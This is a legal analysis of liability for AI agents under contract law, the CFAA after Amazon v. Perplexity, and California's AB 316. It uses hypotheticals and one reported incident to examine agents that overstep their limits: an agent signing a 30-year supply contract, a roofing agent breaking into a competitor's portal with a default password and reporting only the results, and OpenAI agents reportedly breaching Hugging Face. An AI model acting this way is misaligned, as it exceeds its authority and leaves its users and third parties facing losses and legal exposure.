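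The forecast was good, but a comment is a weak basis for a legal rule. Legislatures enacted the sections of the act, and courts in most states treat the drafters' comments as persuasive rather than binding. An AI agent can meet the definition without the comment, because section 2(6) requires independent use without review and only the comment mentions preset programming. The flight-booking agent that bought a ticket from a seller nobody had named was therefore an electronic agent under the section's plain words.

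A user who regrets a purchase cannot rely on the comment to argue that an autonomous program is more than a tool and that its user is therefore not bound by what it agreed. The comment invites courts to "recognize such new capabilities" by reinterpreting a definition, and that definition only determines which programs count as electronic agents. Sections 9 and 14 determine the effect on the user. The drafters wrote in their introduction that electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. They also explained that section 9 ensures nobody attributes a record to the machine itself.

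The user's argument does expose a gap in the drafters' reasoning, though. They held people responsible for software because it had no volition and followed its programming, and they found the intention to contract in how people program and use the machine. In 1999 the same company often did both. Today a small business may use an agent that another company programmed, and neither may have foreseen the terms it accepts. Only its use of the agent then connects the business to the contract. Although the drafters did not make this argument, that use is probably enough, because the business chose to have software buy things for it and can limit what the software may sign more easily than a seller can.

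### Thirty years of printer paper

Suppose a veterinary clinic uses about four boxes of printer paper a month. The office manager gives an agent the login for the clinic's account with a stationery wholesaler and types, "We're nearly out of printer paper. Order more at a good price." The wholesaler's website offers ten boxes at $38 each, or $27 each for customers who commit to 40 boxes a month for three years. The agent accepts the second offer and enters the clinic's name on the form. The clinic now owes $38,880 for 1,440 boxes, which would last it 30 years. The manager finds out when the first 40 boxes arrive.

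Nobody at the wholesaler saw the order either, because its website accepted the form automatically. Under section 14, that does not prevent a contract.

**Attribution.** The wholesaler can show that the order came through the clinic's account with the clinic's password, and UETA expressly allows such proof. The clinic might reply that a sale of this size generally requires a signature, and that UETA defines an electronic signature as something a person adopts "with the intent to sign". No person at the clinic intended to sign a supply contract. But the drafters' comment on section 9 supports the wholesaler. It gives the example of a company's computer issuing a purchase order that includes the company's name, and attributes both the order and the signature to the company. The computer in that example orders goods only "within particular parameters", and the clinic's agent had almost none.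 Under the comment, though, a person's actions also include those of the person's electronic agent, without any such limit.

**Apparent authority.** If a human assistant had signed the contract, the clinic could argue that it had authorised the assistant only to buy paper. The wholesaler would then rely on apparent authority, which binds an employer whose own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had permission. Giving an assistant the login might be enough for an ordinary order, but it is doubtful that it would be enough for ten times the usual quantity over three years.

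It is unclear whether a court could apply this doctrine to software. Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, thinks an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes her describing it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". The Ninth Circuit's ruling on access to websites also treats the person directing an agent as responsible, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). DeMott's view fits UETA, whose drafters distinguished human agents from tools. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so software could bind the clinic in a case where an employee who did the same thing would not.

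Baker McKenzie is more willing to borrow from agency law, and suggests asking what permissions and credentials a company gave its agent and how it presented the agent's authority to others. A court could also avoid the doctrine by asking how a reasonable wholesaler would have understood an order from this customer. Courts usually interpret offers and acceptances this way, and they would consider the same facts.

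Section 10 lets some buyers cancel, but the clinic does not qualify. The right belongs to an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also promptly report the error, return the goods as instructed, and have received no benefit from them. If the manager had typed 40 instead of 4 on the wholesaler's website, and the website had no confirmation screen, the manager could have cancelled. But the manager made no error on the website, and the drafters treat an error by an electronic agent as a "system error". Such an error falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it.

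**Mistake.** American courts are reluctant to release a party from a contract because of its own mistake. The mistake must generally concern a basic assumption and have a material effect, and the party must not have borne the risk of it. Also, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

The clinic must first identify a mistaken belief. The agent read the terms correctly, and the manager had no belief about a contract nobody had mentioned. The best candidate is the manager's assumption that the agent was placing an ordinary order. A court might still put the risk on the clinic, because the manager left the terms to the software and set no limit on quantity or price. So the clinic would want to show that the wholesaler had reason to know something was wrong. The wholesaler's records showed years of orders for four boxes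 a month, but its website was not programmed to compare new orders with old ones, and it is uncertain whether a court would expect a person to have compared them. Unless the clinic can show that the wholesaler had reason to know, it is probably bound.

### 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between computers is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making orders itself, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so the program lost access to those prices. The exchange began to run short of orders.

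B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to quote prices on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set the software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, for sale at 10 bitcoin each when there were too few orders to calculate a price from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

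Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a buyer. They also considered anything he learned before the trades, since someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running may be exploiting it.

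Boonen passed this test because he had set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine had no right to cancel the trades and was liable for breach of contract.

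Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He thought the court should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would necessarily have seen the trades as the result of a major error. Boonen himself had seen this at once. His email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Lord Mance wrote that computers "are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction. The majority considered such a test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through software without reserving any right to review the results, and the majority saw no reason to give them that right afterwards.

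### When no programmer chose the terms

The majority could examine Boonen's beliefs because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. They added that the software could not "develop its own responses to varying conditions". It offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had chosen that price.

Suppose the paper wholesaler also uses an agent, with the instruction "Increase sales." After several months of trying different offers, the agent finds that when the price per box is low, customers' purchasing agents accept long commitments much more often than people do. It starts showing the three-year offer mainly to them. The model's developer has never heard of the wholesaler, and the sales manager who typed the instruction has never thought about purchasing agents. Neither believed that only a mistaken customer would accept the offer, so the clinic's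 defence would fail under the majority's test, even though the wholesaler's software had learned to profit from this kind of error.

The majority took later knowledge into account, which offers some protection. If the sales manager noticed the pattern in the sales figures and left the agent running, the clinic would have a much better case. But this gives the wholesaler a reason not to study the figures, just as a trading firm has a better defence to a spoofing charge if it avoids looking closely at its agent.

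Determinism is also a poor way to decide which software the test suits. A developer can often set a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same text. The model would be deterministic in the court's sense, yet no programmer would have chosen the answer. Boonen's beliefs were relevant because they explained the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* had already expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". A later court could fairly treat the majority's test as limited to programs like Boonen's.

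Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to agents because it does not require anyone to have held a belief in advance. But it works best in extreme cases. No trader pays 250 times the market price on purpose, but a clinic might order ten times its usual amount of paper because it is opening nine branches. A reasonable wholesaler would suspect a mistake in the clinic's order but could not be sure.

### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

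In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the text that the word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even if a person oversees it. Unlike UETA's definition, this one therefore covers systems with or without human oversight. It also expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", so a court would not need to rely on a comment to apply it to AI agents. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that software has a will of its own.

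Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, and to consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the paper order, that person is plainly the clinic, not the company that built the agent, although the clinic may have a separate claim against the company. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

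UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind that would have directed courts to consider the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. It left the rule out because national laws vary widely. A country could therefore adopt the model law and still face the problem in *Quoine*.

Article 8 offers a way around that problem. The other party may not rely on a system's action if two conditions are met:

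- the party whose system acted "could not reasonably have expected the action";
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it did not expect the action.

Neither condition requires anyone to find out what a programmer believed. The clinic would argue that no reasonable user expects a three-year contract from a request to restock paper. The wholesaler would reply that the manager had asked for a good price without setting limits, and that long commitments are a common way to get one. Any warnings from the agent's developer would also be relevant. As users learn more about how agents go wrong, fewer actions will count as unexpected, so the protection may shrink over time. On the second condition, the clinic could point again to its order history. According to the guide, a court can use Article 8 to remove particular terms, so if the clinic succeeded, it might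 keep and pay for one delivery without being bound for three years.

It is less certain that Article 8 would have changed the result in *Quoine*. The two customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 was watching, and the article does not specify whether to ask what a reasonable trader would have known without seeing the trades or after seeing them. The second reading would be close to Lord Mance's test.

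The protection also applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a contract can exclude it. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible", and B2C2 would have relied on that. The wholesaler could likewise add a clause making every order by an AI agent final, and the clinic's agent would probably accept it with the other terms. UETA, by contrast, does not let the parties contract out of an individual's right to cancel under section 10.

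Article 8 as a whole is optional. Some delegates who prepared the model law thought it unnecessary or feared it would interfere with national contract law. It also creates a defence that exists only for software, although UNCITRAL generally wants the same rules to apply whether a person or a machine makes the contract. That objection is reasonable where existing law already has a workable rule on mistake, but Article 8 would fill a gap in a country that followed the *Quoine* majority.

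### Proposals since 2024

Countries have several new texts to draw on. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. These include the one on automated contracting, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In 2025, the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, adopted rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put into their contracts with each other. The institute has not yet approved them.

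In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, has shown less urgency. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven committees, on subjects that include deed fraud and pet custody after divorce, but none on UETA or AI agents. The Commission does have a committee studying how state governments use AI.

Companies may solve part of the problem first. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard, reported in September, that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. If the clinic's agent had used it, and the clinic had classed long commitments as risky, the manager would have seen the three-year term before the agent accepted it. The record could also help the wholesaler, because if the manager approved the order without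 reading it, the clinic could no longer call the contract unexpected.

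## Computer-access law: Amazon v. Perplexity and the agent as "a tool, not a person"

American hacking law treats an AI agent as a tool, much as UETA's drafters did in contract law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on an agent that shops on Amazon through a browser on the customer's own computer. It held that the customer, not the company behind the agent, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. The result might well be different if the browser ran on the company's server. The ruling is also little help when an agent enters a system nobody told it to enter. The offence requires intent, which a tool lacks and the user and developer may have lacked too.

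### The offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The government can prosecute, and a victim can sue. The law firm Cooley lists what a plaintiff must prove in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The defendant must have:

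1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. done so without authorisation, or gone beyond it;
3. obtained information that way;
4. obtained it from a protected computer;
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Act does not define AI, and it applies the same way whether someone types each command or leaves a program running overnight. But its first element requires a person or company with a state of mind, so a court can apply the Act to an agent's conduct only by attributing that conduct to a person or company.

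In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court gave "access" a fairly physical meaning. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The test is whether someone enters a system, or a part of it, that is closed to them.

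### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. It works like any other browser except that it has an optional agent, which Perplexity markets as the Assistant. Suppose a customer in Fresno is logged in to Amazon and types "Buy the cheapest 12-pack of paper towels on Amazon." The Assistant then works in a loop, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes from the court's opinion:

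- The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window.
- It sends the screenshot from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
- The servers send back an instruction, such as typing "paper towels" into the search box.
- The browser carries out the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers work out the steps, but only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The visit looks to Amazon like an ordinary one from a customer's account. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

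### From the complaint to the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon later tried to block the Assistant technically and sent a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity in federal court in California under the CFAA and a similar state law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Perplexity published a reply titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

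On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a plaintiff who will probably win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm before trial. Chesney found that the Assistant entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* explains that the judge treated the two permissions as separate legal requirements, and considered the cease-and-desist letter enough to end any access rights Perplexity could claim through its users. The order barred the Assistant from Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. Perplexity objected that any platform could then shut out any outside agent, whatever users wanted.

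The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold the following week, before it took effect. In its appeal brief, Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026).

The judges were less sure at the hearing on 11 June. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was not really built with AI in mind, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

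### "Whoever" means a person

On 4 August, the panel vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, No. 26-1444, a published opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The customer therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

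The first half of this argument does not establish the second. Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant. The panel took its definition of "whoever" from the federal chapter on firearms, 18 U.S.C. 921, but both that definition and the general one in 1 U.S.C. 1 include companies. Ruling out the Assistant therefore still left the customer and Perplexity, and the panel needed some other way to choose between them.

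The panel decided by looking at which machines were in contact. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in the panel's view those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry to Amazon's servers. The panel also noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. That fact supports both sides, because it shows that the user directed the task and that Perplexity chose the clicks.

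Perplexity had compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address and card number at a checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel did not choose between these comparisons. Amazon's is closer to what the software does, because autofill doesn't decide which product to buy. But the CFAA concerns entry, and a friend could stand behind the customer and advise on every click without entering Amazon's computers.

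The state claim failed for the same reason, although California's statute is broader and covers a person who "causes" unauthorised access as well as one who gains it. The panel said the statute still focused on the person accessing or causing the access. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Perplexity's server sends the instruction that makes the browser open the next page, so the instruction is a cause of that page request in any ordinary sense. The customer's request is also a cause, but that does not rule out the server's instruction as another.

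### Doubt about a criminal law

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in this civil case because the same statutory words also define a crime. According to Ropes & Gray, the panel thought Amazon's theory would require a "novel interpretation far afield" from the Act's purpose and might expose users to prosecution for using an AI browser.

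The court had just decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon, so this worry makes sense only because a second element remains, which is whether the access was authorised. The Fresno customer has an account and a password, so Amazon has authorised the customer to enter. Breaking a rule about which software to shop with looks more like the police officer's misuse of a database he was allowed to open. If Amazon closed the customer's account and the customer sent the Assistant back in through a relative's account, the answer on authorisation could change.

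The panel also ruled against Amazon on the other requirements for an injunction. As evidence of lasting harm, Amazon claimed, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. The panel found this claim weak and abstract, and was not persuaded by Amazon's security concerns. Smith also thought barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

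The panel's holding covers only "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and new evidence could change that.

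### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, whose website let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. The company offered users a chance to win $100 for recruiting friends and, with their permission, had promotional messages sent through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's IP addresses, and Power Ventures switched to new ones.

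The court held that Power Ventures had no authorisation after it received the letter. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's permission is not enough to let them back in. Chesney applied the same reasoning to Perplexity, whose users had given it access to their accounts and which had also received a letter from Amazon.

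The August panel distinguished the 2016 case because it was about authorisation. The court in that case had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook's platform, whereas Perplexity's communications passed through the user's computer. The panel found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. That court found that the extension was not accessing Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than the extension did, because it clicks and buys, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

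So *Power Ventures* is still good law, and a company that does access a site against its owner's express wishes cannot rely on its users' consent. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) notes that some people had hoped the court would overrule that precedent, which a three-judge panel normally cannot do.

### Moving the browser to the company's server

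Suppose Perplexity offers the same service through a phone app. The Fresno customer types the same request, but the browser runs in a data centre that Perplexity controls. Perplexity's server logs in to Amazon with the customer's stored password, requests the pages and pays. The customer can switch off the phone after sending the request, and the paper towels will still arrive two days later.

If Perplexity's machine sent the requests to Amazon, the case would lose the fact that distinguished it from *Power Ventures*, even though the Assistant would still be a tool and the customer would still be the person who wanted the purchase. Cooley thinks direct contact of this kind, or greater control over the agent, could support a finding that the company itself accessed the site. Ropes & Gray likewise advises developers that an agent's architecture matters. If Perplexity were the one accessing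 Amazon, the dispute would be about authorisation, and Amazon's letter would probably override the customers' permission.

Perplexity could still argue that the customer operates the remote browser just as much as the local one, even though it runs on a machine in a data centre. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's post, mentions a copyright case that favours this argument. In *Cablevision*, customers recorded television programmes on the cable company's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman also mentions a case that weakens the argument. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, on Goldman's reading of unclear facts, gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce concert tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses.

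Goldman expects the ruling to make courts look more closely at what an agent's provider does for its users. At some point the provider becomes the one acting, but no one knows yet where that point is. Goldman predicts inconsistent results and high legal costs.

There is some sense in a rule under which the law could depend on where a browser runs, even though the request, the purchase and the effect on Amazon are all the same. A data centre that holds a million customers' passwords is a more attractive target for thieves than one customer's laptop, and a law about entering computers has to identify the computer that entered. But a company can keep every decision on its own servers and avoid liability by leaving the last step to the customer's machine, as Perplexity did.

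Perplexity may still face trouble over where its browser runs. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that what Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with the activity of its own servers. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted the store directly, the August ruling would no longer fit the facts.

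### "Order paper towels"

Before that, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that the panel had misunderstood who chooses to visit the store. A user may type only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then directs the Assistant to enter Amazon, present the user's stored credentials and click through secured pages. In that sequence, Amazon wrote, "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

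This is a better argument than the one about efficient human shoppers because it challenges the panel's claim that the user accessed Amazon. A customer who names Amazon has chosen to enter it, but one who asks only for paper towels has left the choice of shop to the software, like the traveller whose booking agent bought a ticket from a seller nobody had mentioned. In that case, the user accessed Amazon only if choosing a goal counts as choosing the steps the agent takes to reach it. The argument over "human-defined objectives" in federal law raises the same question of whether a stated goal is enough or a person must choose each step.

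But this argument is not enough for Amazon. Someone who sends an assistant out for paper towels with one store card in the wallet has a fair idea where the assistant may go, and the Comet user had similarly saved an Amazon password in the browser. Even if the user did not choose Amazon, it does not follow that Perplexity accessed Amazon's site, because the panel's point about the machines would still apply.

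The court refused to rehear the case on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). A court can refuse a rehearing without endorsing every part of the original opinion, so another panel could still treat a vague request differently.

### Support and doubts

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity throughout. In April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) was influential because of its technical explanation. The panel wrote that the brief explained the system most clearly, and adopted its account, in which the browser fetches Amazon's pages and the Assistant analyses what the browser has already displayed.

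EFF welcomed the ruling as a check on large companies that use the CFAA to bully smaller ones. It says developers often ask its lawyers about the CFAA, even when they only build tools that let other people use websites in new ways. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a separate brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of both statutes.

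McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, and thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Goldman is more ambivalent. Amazon had made clear that it did not want agents in its store, and website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more of that power than they should. If they rely on contracts instead, people may face legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking whether its terms allow their browser.

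Amazon has turned to its contract with customers. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's newly launched AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them.

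A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ did not violate the CFAA by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. A contract claim is difficult for Amazon because its terms most obviously bind its own customers, whom it would rather not sue. If an agent clicks "I agree" for them, the law on electronic agents will generally bind them to those terms, including any that bans the agent.

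### A system nobody told the agent to enter

The panel never had to answer Hinderaker's question about intent. It had decided that the Assistant was a tool the customer used, so the software's own state of mind did not matter, and nobody doubted that the customer meant to shop on Amazon. Both points become harder to establish if the agent accesses a site its user never had in mind.

Suppose a roofer in Tucson tells an agent, "Find out what our competitors charge for a new roof." Two competitors publish their prices. The third keeps its quotes in a portal with a login page. The agent finds the default password in the portal software's manual, tries it, gets in and downloads 800 quotes. The roofer receives a table of average prices with no account of how the agent obtained them.

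The agent obtained information from a protected computer, and neither the roofer nor the agent's developer had permission to enter it. If the competitor pays a security firm $9,000 to investigate, its loss also exceeds the threshold for a civil claim. The only element of the offence in doubt is whether anyone intentionally accessed the portal.

On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the agent did not access the portal, because it is not a "whoever". The roofer might count as having accessed it with the agent's help, by analogy with the Comet customer, but the roofer did not know the portal existed and meant only to learn some prices. The developer has never heard of the roofer or the competitor. If the agent ran on the developer's server, a court might say that the developer accessed the portal, but the developer would still lack the intent.

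The 1984 version of the law covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer. In 1986 Congress changed the word to the more demanding "intentionally" so as not to punish people who strayed into someone else's files by mistake. The roofer's case is not quite that kind of mistake, since the agent typed a password it had no right to use, although no person decided to type it.

A prosecutor might cite the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after he released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled part of the early internet. Morris did not mean to do the damage, but the appeals court held that the government had to prove intent only for the access. He had written the program to get into computers he had no right to use, and it did so faster than he expected. The case is less helpful against the roofer and the developer, who intended neither the access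 nor the harm.

Recklessness about access is not enough for liability under the CFAA. If the developer's own tests had shown the agent guessing passwords in 3 runs out of 100 and the developer released it anyway, that would look reckless, but it would not meet the requirement of intent. One part of the CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The developer would be at greater risk of liability if it had trained the agent to try default passwords, because it would have intended the agent to enter closed systems, even if it didn't know which ones. The roofer would also be at greater risk after asking where the 800 quotes came from and then telling the agent to fetch next month's.

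Commentators took much the same view of a real case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people asked why nobody was charging the company under the CFAA. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick reports a consensus that a violation is unlikely, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He adds that there was little real damage, unlike in Morris's case. The article also quotes TechCrunch's more cynical prediction that the Justice Department might be keener to prosecute if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

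An executive order of June 2026 concerns criminal enforcement involving AI agents. A president can influence how keenly prosecutors pursue such cases, but an executive order cannot change a statute. The Justice Department would still have to prove to a jury that some person or company intended the agent to enter a computer it had no right to enter. In the Tucson case, there may be no such person. The competitor could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

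## Who answers when the software acted alone

When an agent does something nobody asked for, a negligence claim is easier to bring than a hacking claim, but the defendant may still argue that the software acted on its own. A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has barred that defense since 1 January 2026. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, much of which depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If some person or company always answers for an agent, a statute's definition of AI matters little once someone has suffered harm, but it still matters for the duties meant to prevent harm.

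### The defence that California removed

AB 316 is now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule therefore applies to the company that trained a model, the company that built an agent around it, and the customer who gave the agent a task.

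The usual example of the argument is a Canadian case against Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it "a theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California. The law firm Baker Botts, however, says that some AI developers have tried it.

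Legislators removed an argument that would probably have failed anyway. The bill's sponsors wanted to settle the point without years of litigation. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute, complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

### Why the definition had to be autonomy-neutral

AB 316 takes its definition of AI from AB 2885, a 2024 act that gave the state one general definition across its codes. The definition covers an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.

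California could easily have chosen wording that treats AI as an aid to people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) lists 12 other bills from the same session that defined AI, eight of which used the phrase "human-defined objectives". The committee noted that such definitions limit the goals a system may have, while others allow for AI that can determine its own. The committee followed the OECD's 2023 revision and amended the bill to add the words on autonomy, to match international practice.

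That choice matters for AB 316. If the legislature had used "human-defined objectives" instead, a company whose agent had adopted a harmful aim by itself could have argued, on the narrow reading of that phrase, that the agent was not AI. The company could then have tried to use the defence that AB 316 forbids.

The present wording still leaves out software that infers nothing, such as Knight Capital's old trading function. The owner of a simple script could in theory claim that it acted on its own. A court would be very unlikely to accept that defence, since a tribunal would not accept it for a chatbot.

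### What the plaintiff still has to prove

Suppose a property manager in Truckee, a cold town in the Sierra Nevada, connects an agent to a building's heating controls and types "Get the gas bill down." On a January night the agent turns the boiler off. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins $60,000 of stock in a tenant's shop.

When the tenant sues, the manager cannot use the defence that the agent decided to turn off the boiler. But in a negligence claim, the tenant must still show that the manager owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. This should be easy if the manager had set no minimum temperature. The tenant might lose if the manager had set a minimum of 12°C, tested it for a month and checked the alarms, even though the agent plainly caused the damage.

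TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that the bill would impose strict liability (liability regardless of fault) because it removed arguments about foreseeability and user error. The Assembly committee denied this and wrote that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". The Senate committee similarly said that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may still rebut them. The legislature still responded to the complaint by amending the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of other people's comparative fault.

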